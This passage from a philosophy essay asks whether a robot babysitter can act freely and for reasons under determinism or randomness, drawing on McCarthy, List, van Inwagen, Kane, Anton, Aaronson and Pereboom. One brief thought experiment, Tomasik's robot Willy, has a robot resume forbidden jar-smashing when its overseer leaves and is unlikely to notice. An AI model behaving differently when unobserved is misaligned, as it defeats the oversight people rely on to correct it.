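We can now answer Malcolm's claim about the ladder. If the man had not intended to fetch his hat, his brain would have been in a different state, and he would probably have stayed on the ground. Malcolm considered a similar reply, that the intention is identical to a brain state, and rejected it because he could not make sense of that identity. But List's test requires only that physical states implement the intention, as electronic states implement software, and a robot's engineers can identify those states.

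The test can't show whether the state that made the difference was a reason. The look-up sitter's match with a row of its table meets both conditions, and so does the noise level that sets off a cheap baby monitor. We still need something like Arpaly's distinction between an effect of content and a response to what the content favours. But the test does show that the robot's conclusion affects what happens, by way of the wiring, even when we have a full account of that wiring.

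### Deliberating with only one possible outcome

Another objection starts from what deliberation is like. Someone deciding whether to call a doctor treats both calling and waiting as open to her. Van Inwagen has argued that nobody can deliberate about whether to do something without believing that she can do it. He imagines a person in a room with two doors who knows that one is locked, but not which. She can decide which handle to try, but she can't sensibly deliberate about which door to leave by. If determinism is true, every choice may seem to be like this, with only one option open.

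Derk Pereboom, who doubts that anyone has free will, thinks we can deliberate rationally while believing in determinism, as long as we don't yet know which option we will take. John Martin Fischer imagines two doors, one with a million dollars behind it and the other with a den of rattlesnakes. It would be absurd to wait and see which door determinism sends you through. You have an excellent reason to choose the money, and that reason is no weaker if determinism is true.

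Van Inwagen's room suggests that ignorance alone is not enough, because the person in it doesn't know which door she will leave by either. But whether a door is locked doesn't depend on what she decides. In Fischer's case, the person goes through whichever door she picks, even if something determined her to pick it. The robot sitter whose act is determined is in the same position as Fischer's person, because its act is fixed through its weighing of the reasons. It called, but it would have waited if the weighing had favoured waiting.

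Hooker discusses someone who watches a brain scanner that announces her decision to move a finger before she makes it. She may find that she can't choose freely while she watches. Hooker thinks this is because knowing the outcome in advance interferes with her deliberation, and that it doesn't support the idea that determinism itself prevents choice.

A machine that decides by reasoning normally does not know in advance what it will do. McCarthy (2000) points out that such a program has not computed its action until it finishes reasoning, so it is right to treat an outcome as possible if some sequence of its outputs would achieve it.

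McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, sets out how a program of this kind works. One part of it lists the available acts and predicts what each would lead to. Another part compares the predictions and selects an act. For a choice between two acts, a₁ and a₂, in a situation s, his rule comes to this:

Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the agent prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and otherwise a₂

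Result(a, s) is the situation that the agent expects if it does a in s. If the sitter calls the doctor (a₁), the expected result might be that someone examines the child within the hour. If the sitter waits (a₂), it might be that the fever lasts until midnight. These predictions leave open which act will happen, and the program needs both options to have something to compare. Once we add the rule for choosing, only one act is possible. McCarthy calls this a deterministic process that uses a non-deterministic theory.

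A program for noughts and crosses can work like this, or it can look up each position in a table and make the same moves. McCarthy says the table version lacks even his simple kind of free will. The same is true of the look-up sitter, which never represents what would happen if it waited. A practised human act can be similar, since much of the point of training is to replace comparison with an automatic response.

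A deterministic machine can do everything that weighing reasons seems to involve. An incompatibilist can accept this and still say that the machine merely represents options it does not have.

### The consequence argument

Van Inwagen's best-known argument for this conclusion is called the consequence argument. In the 1975 version that Watson reprinted, a judge can save a criminal from execution by raising his hand at a certain time, T. After calm deliberation he doesn't raise it, and the criminal dies. Let P₀ be a complete description of the world at some moment before the judge was born, L all the laws of physics taken together, and P a complete description of the world at T.

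1. If determinism is true, P₀ and L together entail P.
2. Had the judge raised his hand at T, P would have been false.
3. So if he could have raised his hand, he could have made P false.
4. If he could have made P false, and P₀ and L together entail P, he could have made the combination of P₀ and L false.
5. If he could have made that combination false, he could have made L false.
6. He could not have made L false.
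7. Therefore, if determinism is true, he could not have raised his hand.

Step 5 relies on the fact that P₀ is about the past. Van Inwagen's example is the statement that the Spanish Armada was defeated in 1588 and he never visits Alaska. If the whole statement is true, he could make it false only by going to Alaska, because he can do nothing about the Armada. Step 6 relies on what a law of nature is. Suppose a physicist could build a machine that sent protons faster than light, but never does. It might then be true that nothing ever travels faster than light, but it would not be a law.

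The argument also works if we replace the judge with the determined sitter and his birth with its manufacture. It would apply to the neighbour too if her world is deterministic. If the world contains chance but the robot does not, we can start from the robot's state and inputs at nine o'clock, which it can't alter either.

Many compatibilists reply that "the judge could have raised his hand" means that he would have if he had chosen to. This can be true in a deterministic world. Watson notes that this reading makes the principle behind step 4 unacceptable, so we have to decide which of the two to give up. The reading has a well-known difficulty. A man with a severe phobia of snakes might pick one up if he chose to, but if he is unable to choose to, we would hardly say that he can pick one up.

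McCarthy offers another sense of "can" that applies to deterministic machines. We disconnect the wires that lead out of the part that decides, and ask whether any sequence of signals along them would bring about the result. If so, the machine can do it. By this standard, the deterministic sitter can open the medicine cabinet but won't, and when the phone line is dead it can't reach the doctor by dialling. The answer depends on where we make the cut. If we make it at a person's joints, she can jump over a building, since some motion of her limbs would do it. If we make it at the nerves that feed her muscles, she can't, though she can ride a unicycle even if she has never learned. McCarthy observes that with ever narrower cuts, a person could eventually do only what she actually does, which would make this notion of "can" superfluous.

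A robot has to use one of the wider senses when it plans its evening. Van Inwagen could agree but reply that he was asking about the ability to act differently given exactly the same past and laws, which an agent whose sitting is determined does not have.

### Does it matter if there was no alternative?

In 1969, Harry Frankfurt offered a counterexample to the idea that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. The determined sitter with the idle backup circuit was a case of this type. In Frankfurt's version, a man called Black takes the place of the circuit, ready to step in if Jones shows any sign of deciding against what Black wants. Jones decides as Black hopes, for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones seems as responsible as he would have been without Black there.

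Libertarian critics ask how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. If Black relies on a completely reliable sign, something has already settled the decision, and a libertarian will not agree that Jones is responsible for it. If the sign is unreliable, Jones could still have decided otherwise. Philosophers have been constructing cases to try to avoid this dilemma for half a century.

We don't need to settle whether Jones is to blame to answer the question about weighing reasons. He acted for his own reasons either way, and Black's presence did not change them. The determined sitter's case does differ from his, because Black plays no part in what happens, whereas the causes that rule out alternatives for the sitter also produce its phone call. But they produce it through the fever, the refusal to drink and the comparison with waiting, so they do not replace the weighing. Hooker accepts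 that his agents may not be "responsible", if that requires an ability to choose otherwise, and thinks that ethics does better without the notion.

### List's alternatives at the level of the agent

List requires more than this. On his theory, a system has free will if it meets three conditions. It must be an intentional agent, which pursues goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities to choose from. And its intentional states must be the difference-making causes of what it does. He insists on alternative possibilities, so he has to explain how a machine that runs on deterministic algorithms can have them.

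His answer builds on his point about coarse and complete descriptions. He thinks the acts possible for an agent are those its beliefs, goals and other intentional states leave open, even if its exact machine state allows only one. Many machine states can correspond to one agent-level state, and they need not all lead to the same act.

The weighted-random sitter with a seed is a small example. It does nothing if its next pseudo-random number is below 10, and otherwise calls the doctor. Here are two states it might be in at nine o'clock.

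| Agent-level state | Number in memory | Next number | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the child is ill, wants the child well, gives calling odds of 0.9 | 42 | 89 | Calls the doctor |
| The same | 76 | 03 | Does nothing |

Each machine state can lead to only one act, but the agent-level state alone leaves both acts possible. So the robot is deterministic at the machine level and indeterministic at the agent level, without contradiction. List is right that determinism at a lower level does not guarantee determinism at a higher one.

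It is less clear whether this gives the robot a real alternative. A die in the air can land on any of six faces if we describe it only as "a die in the air", even if physics has already determined which one. Nobody thinks the die can choose. List would agree, because a die is not an agent and because he requires the description to be the one that best explains what the system does. But then a coarse description isn't enough to create a power to choose. In the table, the two acts differ because of a number in memory that has nothing to do with the child. The robot's reasons do leave both acts open, but the robot doesn't use those reasons to settle which act happens.

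The determined sitter raises a more serious problem. Suppose its agent-level state includes how strongly each consideration counts, and calling beats waiting 6 to 2. Every machine state that fits this description leads to a call. We can make waiting "possible" again by leaving out the scores, but the scores are what explain the call. In this case the alternative does seem to result from describing the robot too coarsely.

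List has another argument that might help. He says that to explain an act by an agent's goals, we have to assume that the agent had several options, evaluated them and picked one. When we ask why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction, we are asking why it drove on instead of stopping. In this sense the determined sitter had the option of waiting, because it gave waiting 2 points. But an agent's agent-level state may still exclude an option that the agent considers and rejects. The same is true of Kokko's deterministic choice function, which always picks the best of the open options. We can call the rejected option an alternative, but it is closer to McCarthy's sense of "can" than to the fork in the road that List says free will requires.

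List would probably not count our deterministic robot sitter as free anyway. He thinks a system has free will only if treating it as an agent explains it clearly better than treating it as a mechanism. That might be true of a machine so complex that any other explanation was infeasible in practice. He denies free will to thermostats and a simple chess computer because we can explain them perfectly well as mechanisms, and the sitter, which adds up a few points for each act, is not much harder to explain. McCarthy disagrees about chess programs because they compare the results of possible moves, which is all his simple free will requires.

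Which explanations are feasible, however, depends on who is explaining. McCarthy imagines superhuman Martians who can work out a chess program's move by following its electronics, without needing to mention its goals. It would be odd if their arrival took away the program's free will. List tries to avoid this result by treating a good explanation as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists of, just as the success of physics is evidence that gravity exists. He could add that the Martians would miss something if they did not notice that thousands of different electronic states all lead to a phone call because they all represent a sick child. This reply supports agency and difference-making well, but it gives less support to the claim that the machine has alternatives, since the Martians would also notice that none of those states leads to anything else.

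On List's account, a system that waits for a prompt can still be free while it is active, much as a hibernating animal is an agent whose agency is dormant. So standing in a cupboard until the parents go out doesn't count against a robot sitter's freedom.

### "Ought" and the power to refrain

The last objection concerns moral reasons. Ishtiyaque Haji argues that determinism would leave nobody with any moral obligations. He holds that someone ought to do a thing only if she can do it and can also refrain. If determinism is true, he thinks, nobody can do anything except what she actually does. It would follow that nobody ought to have acted differently, because she couldn't have, and that nobody ought to have acted as she did, because she couldn't have refrained. Some things might still be better or worse, but nothing would be obligatory, right or wrong. The determined sitter could then register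 that calling a doctor would be good for the child, but it would never have an obligation to call.

Nadine Elzein accepts the first principle for the sake of argument and rejects the second. She says it is unreasonable to demand the impossible, but reasonable to demand what someone is going to do anyway. Most people could not bring themselves to maim a child, yet they are still obliged not to. The same is true of other kinds of reason. A starving man who is unable to eat may have no reason to try, but one who can't resist eating has as much reason to eat as anyone.

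Haji has another argument for the second principle. If we ought to bring about the best outcome open to us, and the sun will rise tomorrow in every such outcome, then it seems we ought to make the sun rise. Haji avoids this conclusion by limiting our duties to things we could have prevented. Elzein would limit them to things that depend on our intentions. That also excludes the sunrise, but it allows a duty to call a doctor, because even in a deterministic world the call happens only if someone intends to make it. Her restriction suits the sitter better, since its call depends on what it concludes about the child.

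Elzein is left with the odd result that, if determinism is true, nobody ever fails to do what they ought. She tests it on a woman called Ada, who will inherit her uncle's fortune unless he changes his will that afternoon in favour of his two small children, whose mother has just died. While Ada is alone with him, he collapses. If she walks away, it will turn out that she could not have called an ambulance and so had no duty to. But this gives her no reason to walk away. She can't know in advance which of her options is impossible, and her uncle's life and his children's future count in favour of calling whether or not she could ever breach a duty.

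The determined sitter's weighing would be unaffected in the same way, since it adds up points for fever and thirst but none for obligation. Determinism makes a difference afterwards, when we judge what the robot did. Suppose the engineers gave fever too few points, and the robot waited while the child got worse. On the view Elzein defends, the robot did not fail to do anything it ought to have done, although it did much the worse thing and the parents have every reason to get rid of it. She admits that this sounds paradoxical, and suggests that the "can" in "ought implies can" may be weaker than the one that determinism rules out. One candidate is McCarthy's sense of "can", in which the robot could have dialled because the part of it that decides could have sent the signal. In that sense, if robots have obligations at all, this one failed to meet its own.

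## Does randomness help a machine to choose, or make its choice a matter of luck?

The weighted-random sitter seems to have the alternatives that, according to the consequence argument, the determined sitter lacks. If its noise source is genuinely random, both calling the doctor and doing nothing are open to it at nine o'clock. Van Inwagen (2009), in *Metaphysics*, similarly describes free will as the ability, at least sometimes, to take more than one of the forks in the road of time. But he also thinks it is a mystery how anyone could have this ability, because whichever fork the agent takes seems to be a matter of luck.

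### Running the evening again

Van Inwagen imagines replaying Alice's choice between lying and telling the truth. *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism*, an online teaching article, quotes the results from his "Free Will Remains a Mystery" (2000). After about a thousand replays, Alice has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times. Van Inwagen thinks anyone who watched these figures build up would become convinced that what she does in the next replay is a matter of chance. Her original choice was no different from the replays, so it seems to have been a matter of chance too.

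If we replay the weighted-random sitter's evening 1,000 times, it calls the doctor about 900 times (nearly always between 870 and 930) and does nothing the rest of the time. The child is equally ill in every replay, and the sitter arrives at the same odds from the same facts. The first difference between a replay in which it calls and one in which it does nothing is the reading from the noise source. Nothing explains why that reading came out as it did, and it is unrelated to the child.

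The robot's reasons still determine how likely it is to call, but not whether it calls on a given night. Suppose it uses the determined sitter's points, and each point by which calling is ahead multiplies the odds of a call by about 1.73. Tonight calling is ahead by 6 points to 2, so the odds of a call are nine to one, a probability of 0.9. If the child were drinking normally, the lead would shrink to one point and the probability would fall to 0.63. If the child had no fever, waiting would be ahead and the probability of a call would be 0.37.

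Van Inwagen also argues more generally that if free acts must be undetermined, undetermined acts are a matter of chance, and nobody has free will over what is a matter of chance, then nobody has free will. Laura Ekstrom replied that "chance" changes its meaning during the argument. If it means only that the act had a probability below 1, the claim that chance rules out free will just assumes that libertarians are wrong. It may instead mean that the act happened without intention or purpose, but then an undetermined act need not be a matter of chance, because it can be planned. The sitter's call, for example, has a probability of 0.9 and still results from weighing the child's needs.

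### Shabo's comparison with an open lottery

In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo restates the worry without using the word "chance". He takes free will to be a power over which of two acts one performs, and asks how an undetermined choice differs from the output of a device everyone agrees is random.

In his example, Clara can turn a key on a machine that uses quantum noise to light either a red lamp or a white one, with equal probability. She may control whether a lamp lights, but not which one. By turning the key she also accepts a bet, which she wins if the lamp is red. Unknown to her, scientists have implanted a second device in her head, which works only half the time. When it works, it scrambles the signals in her deliberation and makes her equally likely to turn the key or refuse. When it fails, she decides through her own undetermined deliberation, and by coincidence the two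 choices are again equally likely.

Shabo argues as follows:

1. If the implant works and Clara turns the key, her choice is no more up to her than the colour of the lamp.
2. The colour of the lamp is not up to her.
3. So when the implant works, her choice is not up to her.
4. If her choice is not up to her when the implant works, it is not up to her when the implant fails either.
5. So even when the implant fails, her choice is not up to her.

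He calls this the Assimilation Argument. Nothing about Clara or her odds is special, so he thinks the conclusion applies to every undetermined choice.

Libertarians will want to reject step 4. They can point out that Clara acts on her own reasons only when the implant fails. Shabo grants this, but replies that she has reasons on both sides, and that acting on one set doesn't mean it was up to her which set she acted on. If we watched hundreds of replays, we would see the implant work or fail and Clara accept or refuse the bet, but nothing to show that she had power over her choice in one case but not in the other. He claims that libertarians have to say where the difference lies, and that free will remains a mystery until they do. He doesn't claim to have proved that such a power is impossible.

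Shabo needs step 4 because nobody has found a lottery in an ordinary human brain. We don't need this step for the weighted-random sitter, because its engineers installed the lottery. The sitter's odds follow its reasons, whereas Clara's implant makes the odds even whatever she thinks. But Shabo asks whether the outcome is up to the agent once the odds are fixed, and adjusting them beforehand doesn't give the sitter any control over the draw.

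The argument doesn't show that the sitter fails to act for reasons. When the implant fails and Clara turns the key, she does it because she wants the money, even if Shabo is right that the choice wasn't up to her. Likewise, the weighted-random sitter may call the doctor because the child is ill, even if it has no control over whether it calls on any given night.

### Trying to do both things

Robert Kane's answer to the luck objection concerns moments when someone is torn. In his best-known example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She wants to stop and help, but she also wants to get to the meeting. Kane thinks she is trying to make both choices at once, and that each effort makes it uncertain whether the other will succeed. Whichever choice she makes, she succeeds in something she was trying to do. We hold people responsible for such successes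 even when chance could have prevented them. For example, an assassin with an unsteady aim is still to blame if he hits his target, even though he might have missed.

Kane calls these choices self-forming because they help to form our character. Later acts can then be free even if our character determines them, as long as we formed it through such choices. Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, suggests that self-forming choices may be common in childhood and early adulthood and rarer once our habits are settled.

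Engineers could build a sitter along these lines, with one process working towards calling the doctor, another working towards letting the child sleep, and each adding noise to the other. Whichever won, the machine would do something it was already working towards. This improves on the weighted-random sitter, which makes its random choice only after the weighing has finished. But if we replayed the evening, sometimes one process would win and sometimes the other, and Kane's account doesn't explain why a particular one wins on a given replay. The assassin's case doesn't raise this problem, because the assassin was trying to do only one thing.

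Kane's account wouldn't justify adding chance to tonight's decision either. Self-forming choices arise when the agent has strong reasons on both sides, but the sitter's reasons clearly favour calling. The neighbour who sees how ill the child is can ring the doctor freely without being torn, if she became a caring person through her own earlier choices.

In *How a non-conscious robot could be an agent*, Søvik (2022) applies a similar idea about self-formation to robots. On his event-causal theory, the mind is an ordinary causal process, but free will requires an undetermined world. People start life without free will. Innate desires or random choices lead them to do one thing rather than another, and they remember the result as good or bad. These memories make up the "autobiographical self", a term Søvik takes from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. This self influences later choices, and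 their results change it. A choice is freer the more this self contributes to it, and the more the self has already shaped its own development. A car that brakes whenever the car in front brakes has none of this freedom, but a robot that learns from undetermined experiences could acquire some.

Suppose two identical robot babysitters face a crying child on their first night. A source of randomness leads one to sing and the other to leave a light on. Both methods work, and each robot remembers the one it used. A year later, the first robot sings because singing has worked before. Søvik says that in cases like this it is sometimes right to single out the self as the cause of one act rather than another, though he leaves the full defence to his books.

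That seems a good explanation of why the robot sings now, but it is most convincing once the robot's habits are strong enough to leave little to chance. The difference between this robot and its twin, which did not become a singer, traces back to a noise reading that neither controlled. A seed could also have started the same learning process. Søvik would still see a difference, since he thinks an agent can make the future go either way only in an undetermined world. But the luck objection is about whether the agent controls which way it goes.

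### Letting chance in before the choice

*Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* argues that van Inwagen wrongly assumes chance must act directly on the choice. In two-stage models, chance affects only which options come to mind, and the agent then chooses among them for reasons. If the neighbour happens to remember that a nurse lives across the hall, she has that option by luck, but she still decides to knock because the child needs help.

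Suppose a two-stage sitter knows six things it could do about a fever, of which calling the doctor is the best. It draws options at random, putting each back before drawing again, and then does the best one it has drawn. With ten draws, it has about a 16% chance of never drawing the option of calling the doctor. That chance falls to 2.6% with twenty draws and to about one in 9,000 with fifty. In a replay the sitter might do something else, but only because calling the doctor never came up. If it does consider calling the doctor, it always calls, whereas the weighted-random sitter can judge that option best and still do nothing.

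This answers much of the worry about luck, but it gives libertarians less than they may want. Once the options have come up, the reasons determine the choice. The longer the sitter searches, the less likely it is to act differently in a replay.

The physicist Hans Briegel has designed learning agents that use chance in a related way. Such an agent stores its experiences as clips in a network. When it perceives something, its memory moves at random from clip to clip until it reaches one that represents an action. Moves that have led to rewards become more likely. The agent can also reject an action that recently failed and search again before acting. Some of the chance therefore works like brainstorming, with past successes and failures shaping the result. But if the agent acts on the first result it reaches, the random search also determines what it does, and the luck objection applies again.

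In Tomasik's robot Willy, chance enters at a third point, between the options and the choice. Each morning Willy draws pseudo-random weights for how much he values greetings from the experimenter, a rabbit's smiles and the noise of a smashed cookie jar. He then works out which act has the highest expected reward and does it. On the first day the weights are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and greeting the experimenter scores highest, at 0.95, against 0.6 for feeding the rabbit and 0.45 for breaking the jar. On the second day they are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so he breaks the jar. After the experimenter reprograms him to dislike being scolded, he stops breaking the jar, but he starts again when she leaves for a conference and is unlikely to find out.

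Tomasik thinks Willy has a limited kind of free will because he weighs options and responds to incentives. The random numbers stand in for moods and other changes that influence people, and aren't what makes Willy free. In Tomasik's human example, someone means to go to a friend's birthday party, but a quantum event in their brain sends them to an art exhibition instead. He doubts that we want this from a free choice, which has more to do with imagining outcomes and remembering advice.

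Willy's choice always follows from his weights, but the weights are drawn at random. A sitter built like him might treat a fever as urgent on Monday and ignore the same fever on Tuesday because it drew a low weight for the child's pain that morning. We could explain its act by what it valued at the time, but we couldn't explain why it valued the child's pain so little. If chance has to enter before the choice, it does less harm in the search for options, where it can't change how much the child matters to the sitter.

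### Making the agent the cause

Some libertarians think the trouble comes from assuming that events, such as a thought or a change in the brain, cause our choices. On their view, called agent causation, the person herself causes the choice, and no earlier event determines that she will. The neighbour's reasons may incline her to ring the doctor, but she herself decides whether to do it.

Van Inwagen replies that this doesn't block the replay argument. In some replays Alice causes herself to lie and in others to tell the truth, and nothing beforehand explains which she will do. An agent-causal theorist can answer that the choice is up to Alice because she causes it. This position is consistent, but it treats as basic the power that Shabo asked libertarians to account for.

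It is hard to say whether a machine could have such a power. An engineer's diagram of the sitter shows sensors, memory and processors, which all work through events. If the lack of an extra cause in the diagram means that the robot isn't an agent, then the neighbour isn't one either, since a diagram of the neighbour's brain wouldn't show an extra cause. Tomasik argues that adding a soul would only move the problem, since the soul would either follow its own laws or choose at random. An agent-causal theorist will say that he has left out a third possibility, but we have no test for which robots have this power.

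### Do reasons explain only when they determine?

Anton (2025), in *Must Indeterminate Rational Actions Be Random?*, thinks the luck objection requires too much of reasons. She is not a libertarian and leans towards agnosticism about free will, but she denies that an undetermined act has to be random.

She distinguishes two meanings of the charge. The first is that undetermined acts would follow no pattern. But if your uncle accepts a beer nine times out of ten, his behaviour has a pattern, and you can predict it fairly well without assuming that anything determines his answer. The second, which she takes more seriously, is that an undetermined act would be arbitrary, meaning done for no particular reason.

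Anton gives the example of a student, Amber, who has a 0.75 probability of doing her philosophy reading and a 0.25 probability of watching television. She thinks the reading would be better, but she watches television because it is fun. We know why she did it, even though it was the less likely choice and she had a better reason to read. Anton calls such a reason an "enough-reason", meaning that Amber could act on it as things stood, but it did not guarantee that she would. A sufficient reason, in contrast, leaves no alternative.

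Anton calls it the "reason-reason fallacy" to insist that Amber's wish explains nothing unless she also had a reason for acting on that wish and not on the other. Someone who insists on this could also demand a reason for the further reason, and so on without end. We don't demand this in physics. If an atom had a 0.25 chance of decaying and did decay, a physicist cites that chance and has nothing to add about why the atom didn't remain intact.

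On this view, the weighted-random sitter can act for a reason even when it does nothing, provided that its internal states count as reasons at all. Many fevers pass by themselves, and that fact adds 2 points to waiting. But the sitter's lottery creates a difficulty that Amber doesn't face. The sitter does nothing on 100 evenings in a thousand. Without those 2 points, nothing would favour waiting, and calling would lead by 6 points, with odds of 27 to 1. The sitter would still do nothing on about 36 evenings in a thousand. So on about 36 of the 100 evenings, the same noise reading would have made it wait even with no reason to, and we can hardly say that it waited because many fevers pass.

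Engineers could fix this by giving no chance to an act with nothing in its favour. The sitter would then do only what it had some reason to do, as Anton thinks libertarian agents should. But on some evenings it would still act on a weak reason and leave the child without help, despite having a much stronger reason to call. Kokko introduced his deterministic choice function to prevent this.

Anton accepts that libertarians can't completely explain why someone did one thing rather than another. She tries to make this less troubling by asking separately why the person did the one thing and why they didn't do the other. Amber watched television because it was fun, and she didn't read because she was watching television. Both explanations are true, but if Amber had read instead, we could have given the same explanations with the activities swapped, and nothing else about the evening would have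 to differ. Anton's argument shows that an undetermined choice can have a reason, but it leaves open what makes the difference between a replay of the evening in which Amber watches television and one in which she reads.

### Uncertainty without odds

The replay argument assumes that the results settle into a stable proportion. In *The replay argument against agential control*, Pruss (2022) lists three patterns that might appear in a very long series of replays. Van Inwagen expects the first, in which the share of one choice approaches some number strictly between 0 and 1. But if a choice has no definite probability, we have no reason to expect this.

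Aaronson thinks that only uncertainty of this kind, which he calls Knightian after the economist Frank Knight, could matter to free will. Almost everyone would give a probability of one half that the last digit of the Dow Jones share index will be even three weeks from now. But reasonable people have no agreed way to put a number on whether humans will make contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation within 500 years. Programmers know the difference too. A bug that appears only when a random-number generator produces 3456 will rarely cause trouble, but if it appears when a user types 3456, nobody can say how rare it will be.

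Aaronson thinks ordinary quantum chance doesn't help free will. He imagines a robot that gets its random numbers from decaying atomic nuclei, and asks whether it would lose its free will if we replaced only the nuclei with a pseudo-random simulation. He thinks our answer about the robot's free will should be the same before and after, which would mean treating our two weighted-random sitters alike. He admits he is wary of arguments that appeal to what seems obvious, and a libertarian can reply that only the robot with the nuclei has an open future. But changing the source of randomness wouldn't change how a sitter weighs the child's fever.

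Aaronson speculates that Knightian uncertainty might come from quantum states left over from the early universe. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state perfectly, so no outsider could learn everything needed to predict a brain that such states affected. He is sceptical of the idea and claims only that it is sensible and that evidence could refute it. An ordinary digital sitter would lack this kind of freedom, because engineers can copy its program and memory and work out at least the odds of what it will do.

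Neven, Read and Rees (2021) argue in *Do Robots powered by a Quantum Processor have the Freedom to swerve?* that a quantum robot might be different. They accept that probability alone doesn't amount to agency. If a child who loves vanilla ice cream has to roll a die for her flavour, we can describe the result with probabilities, but she hasn't chosen it. But they argue that a system of about a hundred quantum bits is too complicated for anyone to predict even the probabilities of its outcomes, which leaves room for the system to act on preferences of its own.

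This is a weaker kind of unpredictability than the one Aaronson has in mind. He points out that quantum mechanics gives a probability for every outcome if we know the system's state. If a robot's engineers had prepared that state, the probabilities would exist even if nobody could calculate them. The luck objection would still apply, at least partly, to a choice with no probability, because the sitter would call in some replays and do nothing in others, with the same reasons each time. Aaronson treats the stronger kind of unpredictability as a precondition for free will and says that whether a choice is really "willed by you" lies outside science.

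### Why it called, and why it didn't do nothing

How an undetermined choice compares with a sufficiently determined one depends on which of two questions we ask about the phone call.

| Sitter | Why did it call the doctor? | Why did it call rather than do nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Determined | The child was ill and a doctor could help | Calling scored 6 and waiting scored 2, and it always takes the higher score |
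| Weighted-random, with a quantum noise source | The child was ill and a doctor could help | The reasons made a call likelier, but the noise reading settled it |
| Tie-breaking | The child was ill and a doctor could help | The same as for the determined sitter |

Both kinds of choice allow an answer to the first question. Anton is right that a reason can explain an act without guaranteeing it, and the child's fever is still relevant to the weighted-random sitter's call even though the sitter used a lottery. Only sufficient determination lets the sitter's reasons also answer the second question. The weighted-random sitter had the same reasons on the evenings when it did nothing, so they can't fully explain why it called tonight and not then.

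A libertarian can reply that a free choice cannot have such an explanation, since a complete one would rule out the alternative. That may be so, but then the openness adds nothing to the sitter's response to the child, and on one evening in ten it prevents the sitter from doing what its reasons favour most.

A choice can be sufficiently determined even with the noise source in place. Suppose the engineers change the weighted-random sitter so that each point of lead multiplies the odds by 57 instead of 1.73. With tonight's lead of 4 points, the chance of doing nothing is then less than one in ten million, which meets Balaguer's standard for a choice determined for all practical purposes. A replay could still turn out differently, but the reasons explain about as well as they could in any physical machine why the sitter called rather than did nothing. If the lead were only one point, the same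 sitter would take the worse option about once in 58 evenings, and if the two options were level, its odds would be even, however large the multiplier.

The tie-breaking sitter is designed to use chance only in that last case. Suppose its two equally good doctors are Dr Ahmed and Dr Brown, and it calls Dr Ahmed. The child's illness explains why the sitter called a doctor rather than doing nothing, but none of its reasons explain why it chose Dr Ahmed over Dr Brown.

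People can face such ties too, with far more at stake. In another of Anton's examples, a woman called Gwen can save either her daughter or her son, but not both, and has as much reason to save one as the other. If she chooses her daughter, she does it to save her daughter's life. That reason is complete even if she can't say why she didn't save her son.

A deterministic sitter's reasons would not settle a tie either. If its rule were to pick the first name in the alphabet, it would always call Dr Ahmed, and we could explain the choice completely. But alphabetical order is no reason to prefer one doctor to another, so the explanation would be as irrelevant to the child as a noise reading. If we replayed this evening a thousand times, the sitter that breaks ties at random would call each doctor about 500 times, and the child would get a doctor every time.

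## Does it matter that the machine was designed, or that it may feel nothing?

The engineers who built the determined sitter decided that a fever adds 5 points to calling a doctor, and that the sitter should favour whatever helps the child. The sitter may feel nothing about the child's pain when it adds up the points. Attaching a noise source wouldn't change any of this. So someone who thinks that neither determinism nor chance stops a machine from acting for reasons may still say that the sitter's reasons really belong to its engineers, or that a machine without feelings can't understand why pain matters.

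### Professor Plum and Ernie

The objection about design closely resembles Pereboom's four-case argument about human free will. In each case, Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons. The cases differ only in where his selfishness comes from.

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum thinks about what to do, which makes his reasoning selfish enough to guarantee that he kills White.
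2. Manipulators program Plum in advance to reason in this way.
3. Plum grows up in a selfish society that gives him the same tendencies.
4. Plum acquires the same tendencies in an ordinary deterministic world without manipulators.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He argues that no case differs from the next in a way that matters, so Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either. He thinks the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determined the killing in every case.

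The button influences Plum without turning him into a puppet. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, compares its effect to that of a bad smell, which can make people judge others more harshly without stopping them from being agents. He supposes that the button adds exactly 15 units of selfishness, just enough to make Plum kill. If a good journal had accepted Plum's paper that day, it would have taken 16 units, and he would not have killed. So Plum still reasons, and he would have acted differently in other circumstances. But Pereboom thinks he is not responsible in the sense of deserving blame simply for knowingly doing wrong.

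Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that direct manipulation produces a deviant causal chain, like the one that loosened the climber's grip, so Plum does not exercise intentional agency at all. This could be true of a sitter whose engineers adjust its reasoning by radio tonight, but it is less clearly true of one whose engineers finished their work months ago.

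The philosopher Alfred Mele needs only one case. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She knows the exact state of her deterministic universe and its laws, so she creates a zygote that will grow into a man called Ernie, who will bring the event about. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, set out the usual argument from cases like this:

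1. Ernie is not responsible for what he does.
2. No relevant difference separates Ernie from ordinary people in a deterministic world.
3. So ordinary people in a deterministic world are not responsible for what they do.

The sitter's manufacturer is a little like Diana, except that it doesn't know what evenings the sitter will face. But the argument can't show that the sitter is worse off than the neighbour, because if the neighbour's world is deterministic, step 2 puts them in the same position. Anyone who wants to excuse robots but blame people has to reject that step and find a difference between the two.

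Some compatibilists look for a difference. Others reject step 1 and hold that manipulated people can be responsible. Frankfurt, for instance, thinks the origin of someone's motives doesn't affect how freely he acts. Michael McKenna runs Pereboom's argument backwards. He argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in Case 4, and he carries this uncertainty back to Case 1. He also mentions new parents and religious converts who report that their values changed radically in ways they didn't foresee or control. Pereboom accepts that a compatibilist with different intuitions about Plum can reject his argument without being irrational.

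Two cases help to test whether Ernie and Plum are excused because somebody used them as tools. In the first, also from Mele, psychologists erase the values of a gentle woman called Sally while she sleeps and give her those of a killer. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour, sees no good reason not to, and does it. De Marco and Cyr describe a version in which a freak electromagnetic storm has the same effect on a woman called Natalie. Anyone who excuses both women can't be doing so because of a manipulator, since nobody manipulated Natalie.

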